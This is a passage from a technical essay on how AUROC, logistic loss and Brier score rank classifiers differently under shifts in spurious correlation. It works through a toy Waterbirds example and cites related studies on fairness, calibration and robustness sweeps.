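This decomposition comes from work on fairness. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) named the area under the curve for a comparison between groups the cross-area under the curve, or xAUC. One of their examples is a model trained on the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants, where a higher score means a lower predicted risk of reoffending. The company behind the COMPAS risk tool had defended it partly by pointing to similar AUROCs within each racial group. Their model's within-group AUROCs are also similar, at 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants.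 But Black defendants who did not reoffend outscored white defendants who committed a violent offence in only 60% of pairs. With the races swapped, the figure was 81%.

The four numbers show how much the overall AUROC can depend on the mix of groups. If white defendants made up 90% of the people who did not reoffend and 10% of those who did, the model's overall AUROC would be 0.794. If these shares were swapped, it would be 0.627, even though the distribution of scores in each group would be unchanged.

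*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) presents the same decomposition as new, although Kallus and Zhou published it six years earlier. The paper also points out that an average of within-group AUROCs, unlike one of within-group losses, does not equal the overall figure, because it omits the cross-group pairs.

In the symmetric test sets, P(V=1|Y=1) is ρ and P(V=1|Y=0) is 1−ρ, which gives these weights:

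| Waterbird on | Landbird on | Weight | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 | A for M | A for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Land | ρ² | 81% | 25% | 1% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Water | Water | ρ(1−ρ) | 9% | 25% | 9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Land | Land | ρ(1−ρ) | 9% | 25% | 9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Land | Water | (1−ρ)² | 1% | 25% | 81% | 0 | 0.8 |

M's two outputs for water are both higher than its two outputs for land, so the background alone decides every cross-group pair. M always ranks a waterbird on water above a landbird on land, and never ranks a waterbird on land above a landbird on water. On a shared background only the bird's appearance can separate the two, and M does as well as C. Adding up the terms gives

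M's AUROC = ρ² + 1.6ρ(1−ρ)

which is 0.954 at ρ = 0.9, 0.65 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.154 at ρ = 0.1. It drops below the chance level of 0.5 once ρ is less than 0.36.

#### The shape of the curve

As ρ decreases, M's AUROC falls slowly at first and then faster. It drops by 0.058 between ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, but by 0.142 between ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1. This is because M always misranks pairs of two conflicting photographs, and their share of all pairs is (1−ρ)², as the last row shows. At ρ = 0.9, a tenth of the photographs are conflicting, but only one pair in a hundred contains two of them. Measuring M's AUROC after a small shift away from the source therefore gives little indication of how low it can go.

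The AUROC curves of other classifiers can have other shapes. The coefficient of ρ² is the sum of the two cross-group values of A minus the sum of the two within-group values. For M this is 1 + 0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the curve bends downwards. For a classifier that outputs only the background, the within-group values are 0.5 and the coefficient is zero. Its AUROC equals ρ, so the curve is a straight line, and the classifier reaches 0.9 on the source without using any information about the birds.

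The curve can also bend upwards. Suppose a classifier scores every waterbird on water 0.9, every landbird on land 0.7, every waterbird on land 0.5 and every landbird on water 0.1. It ranks a waterbird below a landbird only when both are on land. No such pair exists at ρ = 1, where all the waterbirds are on water, or at ρ = 0, where all the landbirds are on water, so the AUROC is 1 at both extremes. At ρ = 0.5 it is 0.75, a drop that testing only the extremes would miss.

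AUROC is a parabola in ρ, so determining it takes three test sets, while two are enough for the losses. M's AUROCs at ρ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.602, but its AUROC at the average ρ is 0.65. Unlike an average loss, then, an average AUROC over several shifts does not equal the AUROC of any natural "average" test set.

#### Within-group AUROC

Since the weights cause the problem, one could report AUROC within each group and leave out the cross-group pairs. Clinical researchers sometimes do this. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) computes AUROC separately for each patient cohort and then combines the results, because a model could raise its AUROC over all patients by telling apart cohorts with different response rates.

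In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) show how large that reward can be. They study whether embeddings of medical images (numerical summaries computed by a model) reveal sensitive attributes, such as whether a patient with a collapsed lung has a chest tube. Let β be the absolute difference between P(V=1|Y=1) and P(V=1|Y=0). He, Li and colleagues prove that a classifier that uses only V can achieve an AUROC of ½ + β/2, and that within-group pairs make up at most a fraction 1−β of all pairs. At ρ = 0.9, β is 0.8 and within-group pairs make up 18% of all pairs, just under the limit of 20%, so the overall AUROC mostly measures how the classifier ranks birds on different backgrounds.

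Within-group AUROC does not depend on P(V|Y), but this is a weakness when measuring robustness. M and C both have a within-group AUROC of 0.8 on either background at every ρ, so they appear equally robust, even though M always follows the background in a conflict and C cannot use it. The measure misses M's failure because it occurs entirely in cross-group pairs, which within-group AUROC excludes.

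Overall AUROC can also fall without any fault in the classifier. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) examines programs that check only one of the two requirements a language model must meet in a task. On a set of school mathematics problems, the checked requirement is that the answer appear in a box. A checker that detects boxes perfectly ranks every overall success, meaning an answer that meets both requirements, above every failure without a box, but ties it with the failures that have one. Its AUROC at predicting overall success is therefore 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures with a box. Training the language model raised q from 16% to 96%, which lowered the perfect checker's AUROC from 0.922 to 0.519 even though the checker had not changed.

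### Miscalibration that changes the order

All of M's excess loss over C at ρ = 0.5 is miscalibration in the sense of the calibration and refinement split. AUROC cannot detect miscalibration that preserves the order of the scores, so one might expect it to miss M's failure. It catches it because this shift puts the scores in the wrong order. The true frequency of waterbirds at each of M's four outputs changes as follows:

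| M's output | Appearance, background | True frequency, ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.973 | Waterbird, water | 0.973 | 0.941 | 0.8 | 0.308 |
| 0.692 | Landbird, water | 0.692 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.027 |
| 0.308 | Waterbird, land | 0.308 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.973 |
| 0.027 | Landbird, land | 0.027 | 0.059 | 0.2 | 0.692 |

At ρ = 0.5, the frequencies from M's highest output to its lowest are 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. No increasing transformation can turn M's scores into these frequencies, and M's AUROC falls to 0.65. The best possible AUROC is 0.8, which C achieves. At ρ = 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.954 again, while M's is 0.154.

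Between ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, however, M's order is still correct, because the background remains at least as reliable as the bird's appearance and should still decide the order when the two conflict. M's probabilities are already wrong in this range, and both losses penalize that, but no classifier could have a higher AUROC. AUROC falls from 0.954 to 0.896 only because the problem becomes harder. It therefore doesn't reflect the miscalibration caused by a mild weakening of the correlation, and starts to do so only when the background becomes less reliable than the bird's appearance.

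The wrong order also changes the shape of the ROC curve. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve is concave (its slope never increases from left to right) exactly when the true frequency never decreases as the score rises. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) adds that this condition justifies putting a threshold on a score. M's curve is concave at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.5 it is not concave, because it passes through false and true positive rates of (0.1, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9) and so has a deep dent in the middle.

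Pooling M's two middle scores, as in the non-decreasing recalibration of Dimitriadis and colleagues, fills in the dent and raises the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.725. A full reordering would raise it to 0.8. A dent this deep after a shift is a useful warning sign, but a small one is not, because curves drawn from real samples are rarely concave, as Gneiting and Vogel point out.

### Comparing two classifiers across group mixes

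Researchers mostly use AUROC to compare classifiers, so it matters whether a comparison made on one test set holds on others. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, study this question for data made up of several groups. In their main setting, each group's share changes but the joint distribution of labels and scores within each group stays fixed.

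Let F and G be two classifiers for the same label, and let d(g,h) be F's value of A(g,h) minus G's. Let q_g be the share of group g in the data, π_g the share of positives within it, and p the overall share of positives. A random positive comes from group g with probability q_g·π_g/p, and a random negative from group h with probability q_h(1−π_h)/(1−p). F's AUROC minus G's is therefore

Σ q_g · q_h · π_g · (1−π_h) · d(g,h) / (p(1−p))

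Movahhedrad and colleagues call this the comparison identity. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator, which is quadratic in the group shares, determines which classifier has the higher AUROC. F can have the higher AUROC within every group and still have the lower AUROC overall if it ranks the cross-group pairs badly enough.

They then show that no method can efficiently check whether F is at least as good as G for every mix when there are many groups, unless P = NP. For any symmetric table of numbers between −1 and 1, they construct two scores whose AUROC gap is a positive constant times the table's quadratic form in the group shares. All the negatives in group h score h, and the positives are spread over the half-integers around these values, so moving a little probability past a given threshold sets one entry of the table. Deciding whether such a form is non-negative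 for all non-negative shares is coNP-hard. This is a worst-case result, and with a handful of groups an exact answer is quick to compute.

Comparing two classifiers in each group and in each mix of two groups can also fail to show which has the higher AUROC when all the groups are mixed. In one of their examples with three groups, F ranks every pair within a group correctly but ranks pairs from different groups by group number. Its AUROC is 1 in each group, at least 0.75 in any mix of two groups and 0.667 in an equal mix of all three. G's AUROC is 0.708 in all of these cases, so F has the higher AUROC in every group and every mix of two groups, but the lower AUROC when all three groups are equally common.

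#### Two audits

Movahhedrad and colleagues built an audit that certifies the winner for all mixes, produces a mix that reverses the ranking, or returns "unresolved". In one of two studies, they applied it to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet-C. This benchmark contains photographs degraded in 15 ways, such as blur, snow and noise. The label was whether the classifier had made a mistake, and the scores were four measures of its confidence. They compared the six pairs of scores at three levels of degradation, for a total of 18 comparisons.

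When the degradations were grouped into four families, 15 comparisons had the same winner in every family on one half of the evaluation images. On the other half, the audit certified all 15 for every mix of the families. When each of the 15 degradations was its own group, 14 comparisons had the same winner in every group. The audit certified 10 of these and left 3 unresolved. In the remaining comparison, the ranking reversed by at least 0.05 for some mix of the groups.

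The other study compared 35 scores that estimate how uncertain the language model Stable LM 2 12B is about an answer, using 11,019 of its answers to questions from four benchmarks. On the held-out half of the answers, 239 of the 595 pairs of scores had one score with the higher AUROC on all four benchmarks. In 66 of these 239 pairs, some mix of the benchmarks reversed the ranking. One such pair consists of the probability of the whole answer and a measure of agreement among sampled answers. The first score's AUROC is 0.080 higher when the four benchmarks are equally common, but 0.079 lower when half of the questions come from GSM8K and half from TriviaQA.

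Most of the reasons for caution about the 66 come from Movahhedrad and colleagues themselves. Mixes of two benchmarks were enough to find every reversal, so the three-group trap did not occur in practice. The labels also matter a great deal, since one benchmark counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. Of the 62 reversals of this kind on the half of the data used to choose the mixes, only 13 held up on the other half under all three definitions of a correct answer.

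Rank alignment, which replaces each score with its rank within its own benchmark, removed all 66. This agrees with another of their theorems. If two scores each have the same distribution in every group, the one that wins within every group also wins for every mix. In a smaller replication with the model Qwen3-1.7B, one of four consistent winners lost by 0.037 at a mix chosen in advance. Rank alignment reduced the deficit only to 0.026, though the interval around 0.026 included zero.

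Alignment can also discard information, as Movahhedrad and colleagues warn. Ranking M's outputs within each background, using the source at ρ = 0.9, puts all the birds that look like waterbirds first. Among birds with the same type of appearance, it puts those on land ahead of those on water, which is the wrong order for the source. M's AUROC falls from 0.954 to 0.672 at ρ = 0.9 and rises from 0.154 to 0.928 at ρ = 0.1.

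### When one classifier wins under every shift in P(V|Y)

In the bird problem, a change in group shares would mean more photographs with water backgrounds, with the proportion of waterbirds on each background held fixed, so P(Y|V) would not change. Movahhedrad and colleagues also describe a wider class of shifts, in which the group mix among the positives varies independently of the mix among the negatives. A change in P(Y|V) with P(Y) fixed belongs to this class, because the backgrounds of waterbirds and landbirds can change separately.

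The wider class turns out to be much easier to handle. F's AUROC minus G's is now

Σ P(V=v | Y=1) · P(V=v′ | Y=0) · d(v,v′)

which is a weighted average of four numbers. A shift can put all the weight on any one of them. With every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, for example, only d(0,1) counts. F is therefore at least as good as G under every shift exactly when it is at least as good in all four comparisons. An attribute with k values needs k² comparisons, which is still easy to check.

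With logistic loss and Brier score, a classifier that does better than another on waterbirds could make up for doing worse on landbirds. With AUROC it can't, because if it does worse on even one comparison, some shift in P(Y|V) reverses the ranking of the two classifiers. However, the AUROC condition holds for any P(Y), while the condition for the losses holds only for a given P(Y).

C scores 0.8 higher than M on one of the four comparisons, 0.2 lower on another and the same on the other two, so neither is better under every shift. M is never worse than the background-only classifier, because it scores the same on the cross-group pairs and 0.3 higher on each shared background. C and O score the same on all four comparisons, so their AUROCs are equal under every shift of this kind, although C always has the lower logistic loss and Brier score.

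As with the losses, a sweep over ρ is a weaker test. To at least match G at every ρ, F must not lose either cross-group comparison, but it may lose within groups as long as the average of d(1,1) and d(0,0) is at least −√(d(1,0)·d(0,1)). For example, if F leads by 0.1 in both cross-group comparisons and trails by 0.05 in both within-group comparisons, it wins by at least 0.025 at every ρ, but loses by 0.05 on a test set with all the birds on land.

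A labelled source sample with all four cells is enough to estimate the comparisons, but the comparison that matters most for robustness uses only conflicting examples, which are scarce in data such as Waterbirds. Movahhedrad and colleagues simulated their three-group example, where the true gap was 0.042, to see how much data a guarantee needs when it assumes nothing about the score distributions. Their method confirmed the reversal in none of 500 runs with 2,000 examples per group, in 32 runs with 8,000, and in all 500 with 32,000.

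## Why the three measures can rank the same classifiers differently

On every measure, M is the best of the three toy classifiers at ρ = 0.9 and the worst at ρ = 0.1. Between these values, the point at which M stops being the best depends on the measure, and so does whether O, which never uses the background, is better than M.

| ρ | AUROC, best first | Logistic loss, best first | Brier score, best first |
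|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | M 0.954, C and O 0.800 | M 0.252, C 0.500, O 0.929 | M 0.075, C 0.160, O 0.196 |
| 0.7 | M 0.826, C and O 0.800 | C 0.500, M 0.566, O 0.929 | C 0.160, M 0.185, O 0.196 |
| 0.5 | C and O 0.800, M 0.650 | C 0.500, M 0.880, O 0.929 | C 0.160, O 0.196, M 0.296 |
| 0.1 | C and O 0.800, M 0.154 | C 0.500, O 0.929, M 1.508 | C 0.160, O 0.196, M 0.517 |

These are exact expected values, so a larger test set would not remove the disagreements. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, in general, two proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

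### AUROC ignores the size of the probabilities

M has a higher AUROC than C but does worse on both proper scores when ρ is between 2/3 and 0.742, for example at ρ = 0.7. As ρ falls from 0.9, M loses its lead on the Brier score at ρ = 0.746, on logistic loss at 0.742 and on AUROC only at exactly 2/3, the solution of 1.6ρ − 0.6ρ² = 0.8.

M has a higher AUROC than C at ρ = 0.7 because it ranks the photographs better. C has only two scores, so it ties 32% of all pairs, and M separates many of these using the background, which still matches the bird 70% of the time. But M's probabilities were calibrated for a background that matched 90% of the time. Of the photographs to which M gives 0.973, 90.3% now show waterbirds, and of those to which it gives 0.692, only 36.8% do.

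M loses the comparison with C only because of the size of its probabilities. Replacing 0.973, 0.692, 0.308 and 0.027 with 0.903, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.097 preserves their order, so the AUROC is still 0.826, but the logistic loss falls from 0.566 to 0.461 and the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.149. M then beats C on all three measures. The replacement has to be strictly increasing to guarantee the same AUROC. As *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) points out, a map that merges scores can change the AUROC by creating ties. Setting both middle scores to 0.5 would raise M's AUROC to 0.845.

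Flores and colleagues found such a disagreement in real data, without any shift, when they compared models that predict breast cancer risk. Two logistic regressions had AUROCs of 0.601 and 0.606, and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had 0.574. Yet XGBoost had the lower log loss, 0.155 against 0.156, while the Brier scores were equal to four decimal places. Splitting the log loss showed that XGBoost discriminated slightly worse but was much better calibrated. This suggests that a clear lead on AUROC need not carry over to a proper score, but it is only weak evidence that XGBoost is the better model, because the gap in log loss is tiny.

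The measures can also disagree when one model is used for two groups of people. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined predictions of in-hospital death for intensive-care patients. The AUROC was noticeably better for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predictions were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and hardly miscalibrated for Caucasian patients. They note that the public sample was too small to generalise from.

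At ρ = 0.7, M is the better choice for someone who only wants the likeliest waterbirds at the top of a list, but C is better if they will act on an output of 0.973 as a probability, unless they can first correct M's outputs with labelled photographs from the target.

### Overconfidence can hide robustness

At ρ = 0.5, M still predicts from the background and is right half the time, while O is right 80% of the time. O has the better AUROC (0.800 against 0.650) and Brier score (0.196 against 0.296), but M has the better logistic loss (0.880 against 0.929). A researcher who looked only at logistic loss would conclude that M, the classifier with the shortcut, was more robust to the disappearance of the correlation.

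The explanation is in the size and position of the errors. O's outputs are all 0.19 too extreme: it reports 0.99 where the true frequency is 0.8, and 0.01 where it is 0.2. For half of the photographs M makes an error of about the same size, reporting 0.973 for 0.8 or 0.027 for 0.2. For the other half it is off by 0.49, reporting 0.692 where the true frequency is 0.2, or 0.308 where it is 0.8. These are the costs of each error above the loss of an honest report:

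| Report and true frequency | Size of error | Extra logistic loss | Extra Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| O: 0.99 for 0.8 | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.036 |
| M: 0.973 for 0.8 | 0.173 | 0.244 | 0.030 |
| M: 0.692 for 0.2 | 0.492 | 0.516 | 0.242 |

M's large error adds nearly seven times as much to the Brier score as O's error does, but only a fifth more to the logistic loss, because O's error lies so close to certainty. Averaged over all photographs, M's extra logistic loss (0.380) is lower than O's (0.429).

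This comparison depends on how extreme O's reported probabilities are, even if O uses the bird and the background in the same way. If O reported 0.98 and 0.02, its logistic loss would be 0.799, which is lower than M's at ρ = 0.5. If it reported 0.999 and 0.001, its loss would be 1.382, and M would have the lower loss at every ρ above 0.18. At ρ = 0.2, for example, M would have the lower loss even though it would classify 20% of the photographs correctly and O would classify 80% correctly.

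#### When two proper scores must agree

Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves a general version of this disagreement for binary forecasts. If two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, they have the same expected Brier score, but the one closer to one half has the lower expected logistic loss (unless the true probability is one half, when they tie). A forecast closer to one half can therefore have the lower expected logistic loss even when it is slightly further from the truth. For example, if the true probability is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.68, but a higher expected logistic loss (0.545 compared with 0.536).

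*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the Brier score and the log score for an event with a true probability of 0.001. It observes that the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between forecast and truth, while the log score takes account of the relative difference. A forecast of 0.0001 gets a better Brier score than the more cautious forecast of 0.0025 because it is closer to 0.001, but it gets a worse log score because it understates the risk tenfold.

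*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) shows that suitable losses all rank two forecasts the same way if one forecaster has all the information the other has, both use correctly specified models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss.

On the source, M and C meet all three conditions. M uses the appearance and the background, C uses only the appearance, and each outputs the true frequency given what it uses. M therefore does better than C on every strictly proper score at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.5, C outputs the true probability given everything in the photograph, so it does better than M on every strictly proper score. Between those two values, M is miscalibrated and C lacks information about the background, and the value of ρ at which their ranking reverses depends on the score. M also does better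 than O on every strictly proper score at ρ = 0.9, but at lower values of ρ neither is calibrated, so their ranking can depend on the score. C does better than O on every strictly proper score at every ρ, because both use the same information and C outputs the true probability given that information.

A shift in P(Y|V) alone can therefore cause proper scores to rank two classifiers differently, even if every proper score gave the same ranking on the source. This happens because one of the classifiers used V and is no longer calibrated.

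#### Recalibrating before comparing

Dividing O's log-odds by 3.31 corrects its overconfidence. Its outputs change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.8 and 0.2, the same as C's. Its logistic loss falls to 0.500, below M's 0.880 at ρ = 0.5, and its AUROC stays at 0.800. The correction needs no target data, because the relation between the bird's appearance and its species is the same at every ρ. M is already calibrated on the source, so recalibrating it on source data would leave it unchanged.

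Temperature scaling divides all of a model's log-odds by one constant, the temperature, chosen on held-out data. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that log-likelihoods (logistic loss with the sign reversed) are comparable only after each model has its best temperature. In their tests of ensembles of ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, averaging the predictions over altered copies of each test image worsened the log-likelihood before temperature scaling but improved it afterwards. They also found that log-likelihood and the Brier score were highly correlated over a wide range of models, so large disagreements between the two may be uncommon when the test data come from the training distribution.

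Their advice was for cases with only one distribution to calibrate on. Under a shift, the choice of calibration distribution can change which classifier has the lower loss. At ρ = 0.7, M has a logistic loss of 0.566 with its source temperature, compared with 0.500 for C. With the best temperature for ρ = 0.7, M's loss is 0.494, slightly lower than C's. The source temperature is the fairer choice for a question about robustness, because tuning on target labels doesn't test how well a classifier does without them.

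The correction should also be the same for every example, because correcting each group separately can change the overall ranking, as Movahhedrad and colleagues note. For example, suppose a developer recalibrates O on the source separately for water and for land, so that each output matches the true frequency on its background. The four outputs become 0.973, 0.692, 0.308 and 0.027, which makes O identical to M. O now uses the shortcut, which it did not use before, and its AUROC at ρ = 0.5 drops from 0.800 to 0.650.

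### A sweep over ρ can change P(Y) as well

The toy test sets all have equal numbers of the two backgrounds. Many real datasets do not, and then a sweep over ρ changes more than the association. By the law of total probability,

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | V=1) · P(V=1) + P(Y=1 | V=0) · P(V=0) = ρP(V=1) + (1−ρ)P(V=0)

The share of waterbirds is (1−b) + (2b−1)ρ, where b is P(V=1). It stays the same as ρ changes only if b = ½. If 80% of the photographs show water, the share is 0.2 + 0.6ρ, which is 74% at ρ = 0.9, 50% at ρ = 0.5 and 26% at ρ = 0.1.

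This drift can move the proper scores of a classifier that has nothing to do with the background. Take the source with 80% water backgrounds and ρ = 0.9, and build the best classifier that uses only the bird's appearance. Since 74% of the photographs show waterbirds, it outputs 0.919 for a bird that looks like a waterbird and 0.416 for one that looks like a landbird. Its average logistic loss is 0.243 on waterbirds and 0.933 on landbirds. Neither figure depends on the background, so the classifier is risk-invariant for any fixed P(Y). But the sweep replaces waterbirds with landbirds:

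| ρ | Share of waterbirds | Logistic loss | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 74% | 0.422 | 0.134 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.588 | 0.190 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.754 | 0.246 | 0.800 |

The losses plotted against ρ look just like those of a classifier with a moderate shortcut. The AUROC correctly stays flat, as it does under plain label shift. C would not have this problem, but only because its average loss happens to be the same on both classes.

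An unbalanced V can distort either AUROC or the losses, depending on the classifier. M's loss lines do not change with b, because its losses are equal in the two aligned cells and equal in the two conflicting cells, and the aligned cells always have a total share of ρ. But its AUROC at ρ = 0.5 rises from 0.650 to 0.704 when 80% of backgrounds are water, because fewer pairs then consist of birds on different backgrounds.

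The chest X-ray experiment of Makar and colleagues is a case of such drift. The label is pneumonia and the possible shortcut is the patient's sex. Their training set has P(Y=1) = 0.3 and ρ = 0.9. Their shifted test set has ρ = 0.5, for which the identity above gives P(Y=1) = 0.5 for any mix of men and women. The share of pneumonia cases must therefore have risen from 30% to 50%, although their family of shifts holds P(Y) fixed. They report AUROC, which this rise cannot affect for a classifier that ignores sex. If they had reported logistic loss, the extra pneumonia cases alone might have caused some of its change.

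The simplest precaution is to balance V in every test set. If that is impractical, one can fix P(Y) and vary P(V|Y). With 30% positives, independence of Y and V then means that 30% of each group is positive, and a single ρ no longer describes the test set. Reporting the share of positives beside each point at least lets readers see whether that share changed.

### A flat curve can still be a bad one

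O's curves are perfectly flat on all three measures, and its logistic loss is worse than that of answering 0.5 to everything. The constant answer is also perfectly flat. On balanced classes it is even calibrated, which is why Flores, Smith and colleagues warn that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Stability across shifts and quality at any one of them are separate properties, and the toy classifiers combine them in different ways:

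| Classifier | Logistic loss at ρ = 0.5 | Rise from ρ = 0.9 to 0.1 | Brier score at ρ = 0.5 | Rise | AUROC at ρ = 0.5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.500 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| O | 0.929 | 0 | 0.196 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| M | 0.880 | 1.256 | 0.296 | 0.443 | 0.650 | 0.800 |

Ranking by the rise alone would tie O and the constant answer with C and place all three ahead of M. Ranking by the loss at ρ = 0.5 alone would place M ahead of O on logistic loss and would not show that only M gets worse as ρ falls further. Each loss is linear in ρ, so a paper can report both its level and its slope in little space.

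A classifier's drop in AUROC can be misleading, as in the chest X-ray results of Makar and colleagues. Rex, a training method that penalises differences in loss between groups, had an AUROC of 0.60 on the source and 0.57 after the shift. A standard network trained on reweighted data, in which sex and pneumonia were independent, fell from 0.86 to 0.69. Its drop was more than five times as large, yet it was clearly better than Rex on both test sets. The method that Makar and colleagues propose also dropped more than Rex, from 0.85 to 0.75, but had the highest AUROC of any method after the shift. Rex's results come from only five simulations and have standard errors of nearly 0.04, so its drop of 0.03 cannot be distinguished from no drop or from one twice as large.

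M's performance at a given ρ can look acceptable on one measure and unacceptable on another. Its AUROC is above chance once ρ exceeds 0.36, but it does better than a constant answer of 0.5 only when ρ exceeds 0.58 on the Brier score and 0.62 on logistic loss. So when ρ is between about 0.36 and 0.58, M ranks photographs better than chance but does worse than the constant answer on both proper scores.

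At ρ = 0.4, for instance, M has an AUROC of 0.544, a logistic loss of 1.037 and a Brier score of 0.351, and it misclassifies about 60% of the photographs. But its scores are still useful for finding waterbirds. Of 1,000 photographs, the 220 with the highest score include 160 waterbirds, or 73%, compared with 50% in the whole set. The probabilities are much less accurate. M assigns each of those 220 photographs a 97.3% probability of showing a waterbird, which implies about 6 landbirds among them, when there are actually 60.

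## Experiments that vary P(Y|V) at test time

Researchers can calculate the loss in each cell directly for the toy classifiers, but they have to estimate it for a trained neural network. They usually do this with a sweep, in which they train the network once and score it on a series of test sets that differ only in ρ.

### How to build a sweep

A sweep usually starts from one pool of labelled photographs, sorted into the four cells. With resampling, the researcher draws a new test set for each ρ, taking a share of ρ/2 from each aligned cell and (1−ρ)/2 from each conflicting cell. With reweighting, every photograph stays in every test set, but those in the cell with Y = y and V = v get the weight

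w(y,v) = P_t(Y=y, V=v) / P_s(Y=y, V=v)

where P_s describes the pool and P_t the test set it should imitate. A loss is then a weighted average over photographs. AUROC needs a weight for each pair of photographs, which is the product of their two weights.

Only P(V|Y) should change along the sweep. P(Y), the classifier and its temperature have to stay fixed. The mix of photographs within each cell has to stay fixed too, so draws from a cell must be random. Reweighting makes the loss curve a straight line and the AUROC curve a parabola by construction, so the shapes of these curves can show that something besides P(V|Y) has changed only when the test sets are collected separately.

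The scarcity of conflicting examples makes the estimates noisy. Suppose the pool has 1,000 photographs at ρ = 0.9, of which 100 are conflicting. Resampling without repeats to imitate ρ = 0.1 keeps all 100 conflicting photographs but only 11 aligned ones. Reweighting keeps all 900 aligned photographs but is hardly more precise, because 90% of the weight falls on the same 100 conflicting ones. Either way, the estimate of M's logistic loss has a standard error of about 0.088, compared with 0.029 for 1,000 new photographs collected at ρ = 0.1. The standard error for C's AUROC is 0.036 with reweighting and 0.013 with the new photographs.

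Drawing the conflicting photographs repeatedly adds no information, and a standard error that counts the copies as separate photographs will be too small. The standard error of AUROC will also be too small if it treats pairs as independent. Fifty waterbirds on land and 50 landbirds on water make 2,500 pairs, but C's AUROC on them has a standard error of 0.04, seven times what 2,500 independent pairs would give.

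In artificial datasets like Waterbirds, a researcher can paste any bird onto any background, so no combination is in short supply. The same birds can then appear in every test set, so differences between the test sets come from the backgrounds and not from which birds were sampled.

### The original bird experiment

The sweeps that Makar and colleagues published in 2022 used image classifiers that are small by today's standards. For the bird experiment, they built training sets with ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, flipped 1% of the labels at random and ran 20 simulations. Training at ρ = 0.9 tests whether a method resists a shortcut that improves predictions on the source distribution. Training at ρ = 0.5 offers no such shortcut, so it tests whether a method helps or hurts when it isn't needed. Makar and colleagues conclude that their method makes better use of limited data even then.

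Their method has two parts. The first is to weight each training example by

u(y,v) = P(Y=y) · P(V=v) / P(Y=y, V=v)

which makes the training set imitate one in which Y and V are independent. At ρ = 0.9 with balanced classes, aligned photographs get a weight of 0.56 and conflicting ones a weight of 5. With unlimited data these weights would be enough, because the best classifier for the reweighted distribution ignores the background. With limited data, a few heavily weighted photographs have a large influence on the result.

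The second part is a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the network's internal representations of the two V groups, computed with the same weights. At ρ = 0.9, C's average output is 0.644 on water and 0.356 on land because most photographs with water show waterbirds. Without the weights, the penalty would increase because of this difference, even though C ignores the background. With them, both averages are 0.5.

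In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) describe how the procedure sets the penalty strength. It discards every setting whose discrepancy on validation data differs significantly from zero, then picks the remaining one with the lowest logistic loss. Logistic loss, a proper score, therefore helps to choose the model, although the main plots show AUROC.

The baselines include a network trained in the usual way and the same network trained on reweighted data. In the main results, the weighted penalty gives the more robust classifier when the correlation changes. The same is true in Makar and colleagues' appendix results for logistic loss and the Brier score.

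This is good evidence that their main finding doesn't depend on the choice of AUROC, but it covers only one dataset and one training correlation. The results are plotted but not tabulated, so they show the order of the methods much more clearly than the size of the gaps. The networks also learned from the same noisy labels with similar training losses, so they may well have been about equally overconfident. In the toy example, M had a lower logistic loss than O at ρ = 0.5 only because O was so much more overconfident. A comparison among similarly trained networks is unlikely to produce that kind of reversal.

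#### What the flipped labels change

Suppose a classifier recognises every bird perfectly, the classes are balanced and 1% of the test labels are wrong. Its best possible outputs are 0.99 and 0.01, which give a logistic loss of 0.056, a Brier score of 0.0099 and an AUROC of 0.99. With clean labels, it could achieve 0, 0 and 1. If only the training labels are wrong, outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.010, 0.0001 and 1 on the clean test set.

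These limits are close to perfect, but flipped test labels can still affect a comparison between classifiers:

| Classifier, scored with 1% of labels flipped | Logistic loss | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, outputs 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| Always right, outputs within 10⁻¹² of 0 or 1 | 0.276 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| Right 95% of the time, outputs 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.056 | 0.941 |

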